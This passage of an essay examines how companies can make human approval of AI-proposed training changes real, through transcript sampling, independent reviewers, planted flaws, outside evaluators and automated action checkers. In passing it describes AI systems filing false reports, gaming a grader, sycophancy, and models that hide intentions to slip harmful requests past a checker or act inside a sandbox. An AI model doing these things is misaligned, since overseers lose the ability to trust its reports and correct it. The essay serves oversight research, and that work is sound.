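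Rare flaws matter because training makes whatever scores well more common. A trick in 1% of the pilot's transcripts could be in most transcripts after three weeks of training. The reviewer is more likely to find such a flaw if she draws part of her sample from the highest-scoring transcripts. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts contain the trick, and all 20 are among the top 100. Reading 14 random transcripts from the top 100 would then give her about a 96% chance of seeing it ($1-0.8^{14}\approx0.96$). She should still draw some from the whole pilot, in case the flaw is elsewhere.

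The preparer must not choose the sample or be able to edit it. Write-once storage, which OpenAI recommends, helps prevent editing, and a person can choose the sample by picking transcript numbers after the pilot has ended. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises a false report when she reads it. That is not a safe assumption for someone reading fifty transcripts in a row, since most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command that was plainly on their screens.

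### A second summary from a separate source

A company can ask another person or AI model to summarise the same pilot. This helps meet the information and understanding conditions and takes little of the reviewer's time. The second summary has to be based on the transcripts, because one based on the first summary will probably repeat the rise from 58% to 83%. It also helps to ask a specific question, such as "How many of the reported checks took place?"

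The benefit depends on whether the two sources miss different things. Suppose that each summary omits 40% of material flaws. If the omissions are independent, both summaries omit only 16%. But suppose that half of each source's omissions come from a blind spot that both share, so that neither ever reports 20% of the flaws. Each then misses a quarter of the rest, and the share that both omit is

$$0.2+0.8\times0.25^2=0.25.$$

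A third summary with the same blind spot would reduce this to about 21%, and no number of them could bring it below 20%.

A model from another developer probably shares fewer blind spots with the preparer. However, a company may not want to send a competitor the transcripts of an unreleased model. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, or assign an employee, who will be slower. If the reviewer reads only the passages where the summaries disagree, she saves time but misses every flaw that both omit.

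### Fewer and larger decisions

Grouping small decisions helps meet the time condition. A reviewer with 120 working hours during a three-week run can give 36 minutes to each of 200 changes, or ten hours to each of 12 groups. Ten hours is enough to compare the latest data with the original and open some transcripts. People also seem more critical of larger units, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. In the grader example, the company could treat the run's objective as its own decision and set aside a week for it, instead of approving the grader along with the chips and the budget.

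Grouping can also hide a bad change among good ones. If a group contains one flawed grader and 16 useful repairs, refusing the whole group means losing the repairs. This puts the reviewer in the position of Romer and Rosenthal's voters, so she needs to be able to reject single items. A mistake about a whole group also does more damage than a mistake about one change. The case for grouping rests on indirect evidence, and the right group size probably differs between data filters and graders.

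### Two independent reviewers

If two reviewers each catch half of the flawed proposals independently, together they catch three quarters. Adding a second reviewer therefore serves the dependence condition, and also the understanding condition if the two know different things. In practice the gain can disappear. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Linda Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that two people on a simulated flight were as likely as one to miss events that the computer failed to announce, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions.

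Those crews worked side by side, but reviewers of a training run could work separately and record their verdicts before learning each other's. Many European breast screening programmes do something similar. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further step settles disagreements. A second reviewer who reads only the same two pages would be of little use with the flawed grader, so the company could also give the reviewers different material, with one examining the grader's criteria and the other its transcripts.

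Two reviewers take twice as many hours as one and raise more false alarms. If each independently suspects 20% of sound proposals, at least one will suspect 36% of them ($1-0.8^2$). The company then needs a quick way to investigate suspicions, or it will soon find reasons to ignore the second reviewer.

### Proposals with known flaws

Even with these remedies, the company would not know whether its reviewers catch flaws. Airports have the same problem with X-ray operators, who may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the operator stops the bag, and then reveals the test. Planting flawed training proposals, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, would similarly measure the reviewers' detection rate and give the company the most direct evidence of dependence it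 could get.

Planting flaws might also raise the detection rate. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting makes flaws less rare, so reviewers may keep looking for them. The comparison is loose, because finding a shape in a picture differs from finding a fault in a grader.

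Suppose a company wants to tell a reviewer who catches 50% of flaws from one who catches 80%. It plants $n$ flawed proposals and sets a pass mark. It accepts a 5% chance that the weaker reviewer passes and a 20% chance that the stronger one fails. The usual approximation gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.842\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}}{0.8-0.5}\right)^2\approx15,$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the two accepted risks. Because a reviewer can't catch a fraction of a proposal, the exact calculation gives a slightly larger number.

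| Planted proposals | Pass mark | Chance that a 50% reviewer passes | Chance that an 80% reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 74% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 68% |
| 16 | 12 | 4% | 80% |
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 97% |

So about 16 are enough for one reviewer. To show that a new procedure has raised detection from 50% to 80%, the company needs about 39 before the change and 39 after it, because it has to estimate both rates.

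If a head of research sees four proposals a month and one in ten is planted, it takes 40 months to reach 16 planted proposals, and the company will have replaced the preparer several times by then. The test is practical for the smaller changes during a run. With 200 changes in three weeks, ten of them planted, a company reaches 16 in about five weeks. For large decisions, it can pool the results of several reviewers, which measures the group and not any one person, or ask them to judge old proposals in a separate exercise.

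Someone outside the review has to keep the list of plants and make sure that none of them runs on the cluster. That person also has to invent convincing flaws, and can plant only the kinds that somebody has already thought of. If the company had planted a few graders that read only final answers, and the head of research had missed them, it would have known that her signature on a grader meant little.

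Chan and colleagues propose a harsher test of the whole oversight system. In a copy of its research environment, the company explicitly instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate results, then reports the share of attempts it detects. Unlike an ordinary planted flaw, this test covers deliberate concealment, but it can't show whether an AI system would try such things unprompted.

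### What a company could record

Planted flaws test reviewers on invented cases, while most of the measures Chan and colleagues propose concern real work. Four of them relate to approval.

Their survey on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions would cover launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams and deploying a model. It would ask who produced the options and the memo, whether an AI system raised a concern that changed the decision, how crucial the AI's part was, and what oversight it had. In the flawed grader case, the answers would show that agents supplied the options, the memo and the recommendation, and that the head of research changed nothing. That would be a reason to look more closely at the decision, though it wouldn't show that the decision was bad.

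A second measure would use software to classify what is on researchers' screens and report the share of their time spent on each activity, including reviewing AI-written code and analyses. If proposals need five hours of checking and reviewers spend ten minutes, the time condition has failed. Employees may reasonably object to such software.

Retrospectives on oversight come closest to measuring results. The company draws a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses and logs of how a training run was monitored. It records what review each item received, which defects were found, when, and how serious they were. These records can help estimate the detection rate, the share of flawed proposals that reviewers stopped, which an approval rate doesn't show. Suppose reviewers stopped 15 flawed proposals and approved 200 others, and specialists later found material flaws in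 10 of those 200. The detection rate is then at most 60% ($15/25$), and lower if the specialists missed any flawed proposals.

Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work is harder because people give risky work more review, so reviewed work may contain more defects even if the review is good. Assigning the amount of review at random would solve this, but risky work would sometimes get too little. Defining a defect is also a problem, one that Chan and colleagues expect to be fairly easy for code and much harder for research papers.

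Finally, the permission list that Chan and colleagues recommend for AI systems serves the authority condition, because nobody can refuse a change that agents are allowed to make alone. If the list lets agents replace a grader without approval, the company at least knows that it has given up that decision.

Chan and colleagues consider the survey, the time records and the permission list the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, and expect retrospectives to take the most work. They think the measures are most useful together. For example, more use of AI in important decisions would be more concerning if defects were also rising, since the oversight gap would then probably be growing. Companies have reasons to keep the results private, especially those of the survey, which would reveal how they make decisions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*,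 a paper from the think tank RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting from AI companies on how much research is automated or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to improvements.

### Review by outsiders

A company that collects all this can still interpret it too favorably. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The evidence included an internal survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially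 before automating it fully.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in the key areas. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. An internal reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was plausible would have had no reason to object.

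The review led Anthropic to revise the report, but it came too late to affect any decision about training Opus 4.6. METR also depended on Anthropic for much of the information it reviewed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Embedded evaluators are meant to involve outsiders earlier in a model's development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier.

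According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

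Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators start with narrower access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

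OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and may set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints and transcripts. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers. Assessing that claim is very close to reviewing a training objective. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

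Access of this kind could have exposed the flawed grader, and it serves the information and understanding conditions. It does less for authority, because the reported terms cover access and publication but not a right to stop a run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has an interest in the success of embedded evaluation, but here it is acknowledging a possible limit of its own work.

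Evaluators' financial ties to Anthropic are the other weak point. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially. The first one it named was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties.

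### When approval protects the system and not the public

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that such remedies deserve so much trust. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable, so officials adopt tools they would otherwise have to reject. The requirement also shifts blame for errors from the vendor and the agency to the clerk who was supposed to catch them. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, had earlier called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

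This charge is serious when applied to AI development. A company can point to the head of research's signature when regulators ask who controls its agents. That signature may be why nobody asked whether agents should design graders at all. If the next model turns out to be dishonest, she could be blamed because she signed. Better sampling and a second reviewer might make these problems worse by making the procedure look more impressive.

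However, Green objects to oversight that nobody has shown to work. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to present evidence that the proposed human oversight is effective, before a democratic body decides whether to approve the algorithm. Planted flaws and retrospectives would provide that kind of evidence. If they show that a reviewer catches 10% of bad graders, the company should stop calling her signature a safeguard and record the decision as unreviewed. Whoever decided to rely on her should then take the blame.

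Part of his objection remains. He has in mind public agencies, which answer to voters, at least in principle. Here, the company designs both the grader and the test of its reviewer, and may publish neither. Embedded evaluators could check both, but they can't decide for the public whether agents should do this work.

### Automated checks instead of tired people

Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen instead to hand most approvals of routine agent actions to another AI system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands freely. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies it.

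In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times, about 200 times as often.

A person asked 720 questions will answer them badly, switch them off, or write a rule that lets everything through, but a person asked three can think about each one. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped 89% and was not subject to fatigue. Insisting on human approval for such commands would mean accepting more harm just to have a person sign off.

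This argument is largely convincing for routine actions, but OpenAI's counts are not evidence for it because they give only an approval rate. A company needs the detection rate, which is easier to measure for software than for people because the company can run a software check on thousands of planted cases.

The larger difficulty is that a training decision may never reach such a check. When an agent writes a grader's criteria, it edits a text file that it has permission to edit. The edit happens inside the sandbox, among the 9,280 actions that nobody reviews, and nothing in the file looks dangerous. Anthropic reports that its own automated check stopped Claude from deleting jobs on hundreds of chips where training was in progress, but the check did not assess whether those runs were training the right thing.

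### Leaving the step to people

Perhaps AI systems should not carry out a step that people can't genuinely approve and an automated check can't judge. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face made a related argument about agents in general in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), which is that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. For training, the argument is that a company that delegates a decision it can't review has in effect let an AI system decide how to build the next one. Errors may then pass from model to model, while the people who could have noticed them lose the skill to do so. Working faster doesn't justify that risk, and there is no harm in keeping the old grader for another month.

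The case for not relying on approval is most persuasive for choices such as a new objective for honesty, where mistakes are hard to detect and tests reveal little. It is much weaker for removing duplicates from a dataset, where a simple test can show whether the agent did the job. Handing a step back to people doesn't necessarily make it safe, since people chose the thumbs-up signal that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

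A company could also automate the step but limit the pace. If a sound review takes five hours and the reviewer has 40 hours a week, agents may submit at most eight proposals a week. They can spend any remaining effort on better evidence for those eight. This gives up much of the speed that made automation attractive, which is a disadvantage when competitors accept no such limit. It is still less drastic than a ban, and it shows how much speed a company must give up for approval to be genuine.

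### Control "in actual fact"

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, accepts that argument's aim but rejects the prohibition. In November 2026 he wrote that people should stay in control of AI development, "not just in name but in actual fact", and that he supports laws worldwide to enforce this. He distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and produces its successor by itself, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

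Ball thinks METR's study of Anthropic shows weak recursion. Models are improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people very often specify those tasks. Sarma and colleagues agree that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. A ban on using AI to build AI would therefore prohibit a normal form of technical progress and give up its benefits in medicine and materials. It would also hurt safety, because every frontier company relies on AI to monitor agents and carry out alignment research. Ball would prefer embedded evaluators, audits and disclosure of incidents.

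This is a good argument against a ban, but it is less help in recognising whether people actually have control, because the line between weak and strong recursion depends on who plans the work. In the grader example, people set the goal, agents worked on a limited part of it, and a person approved the result. That is weak recursion by Ball's definition, yet the company lost control of the training objective. To be useful in law, his standard needs something like a measured detection rate, because a company can truthfully say that its researchers specify every task even if they approve whatever comes back.

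### Who controls the automated checker

Ball's point about monitoring leads to a further difficulty, because an automated checker is itself a product of AI development decisions. Somebody chose its model, instructions and test examples, and AI agents may have prepared all three choices. Trębacz and colleagues keep the checker separate from the agent doing the task, since that agent is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. But both are OpenAI models and may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the checker does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model can make a harmful request look harmless or do its work inside the sandbox.

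Anthropic writes the main rules for its own check, and customers can add actions that it must never approve. Apollo Research tested the check with invented attacks, then retested it after Anthropic had strengthened it, using a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Keeping the second set secret matters more than the exact figures, because a developer that knows the test cases can adjust its checker to them, much as a model can learn to satisfy a grader.

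People can control a checker more closely than 720 separate requests, because the checker changes perhaps a few times a year. A company can therefore spend weeks examining each change, using planted cases, outside testers and a named person who can refuse it. The agents under review should have no permission to alter the checker. People also have to keep reviewing what it approves. Answering 720 prompts at a minute each takes 12 hours, and in that time a reviewer could examine 60 of the 713 approvals for 12 minutes each. If she found nothing wrong, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the approvals were bad, though about 35 could still be bad.
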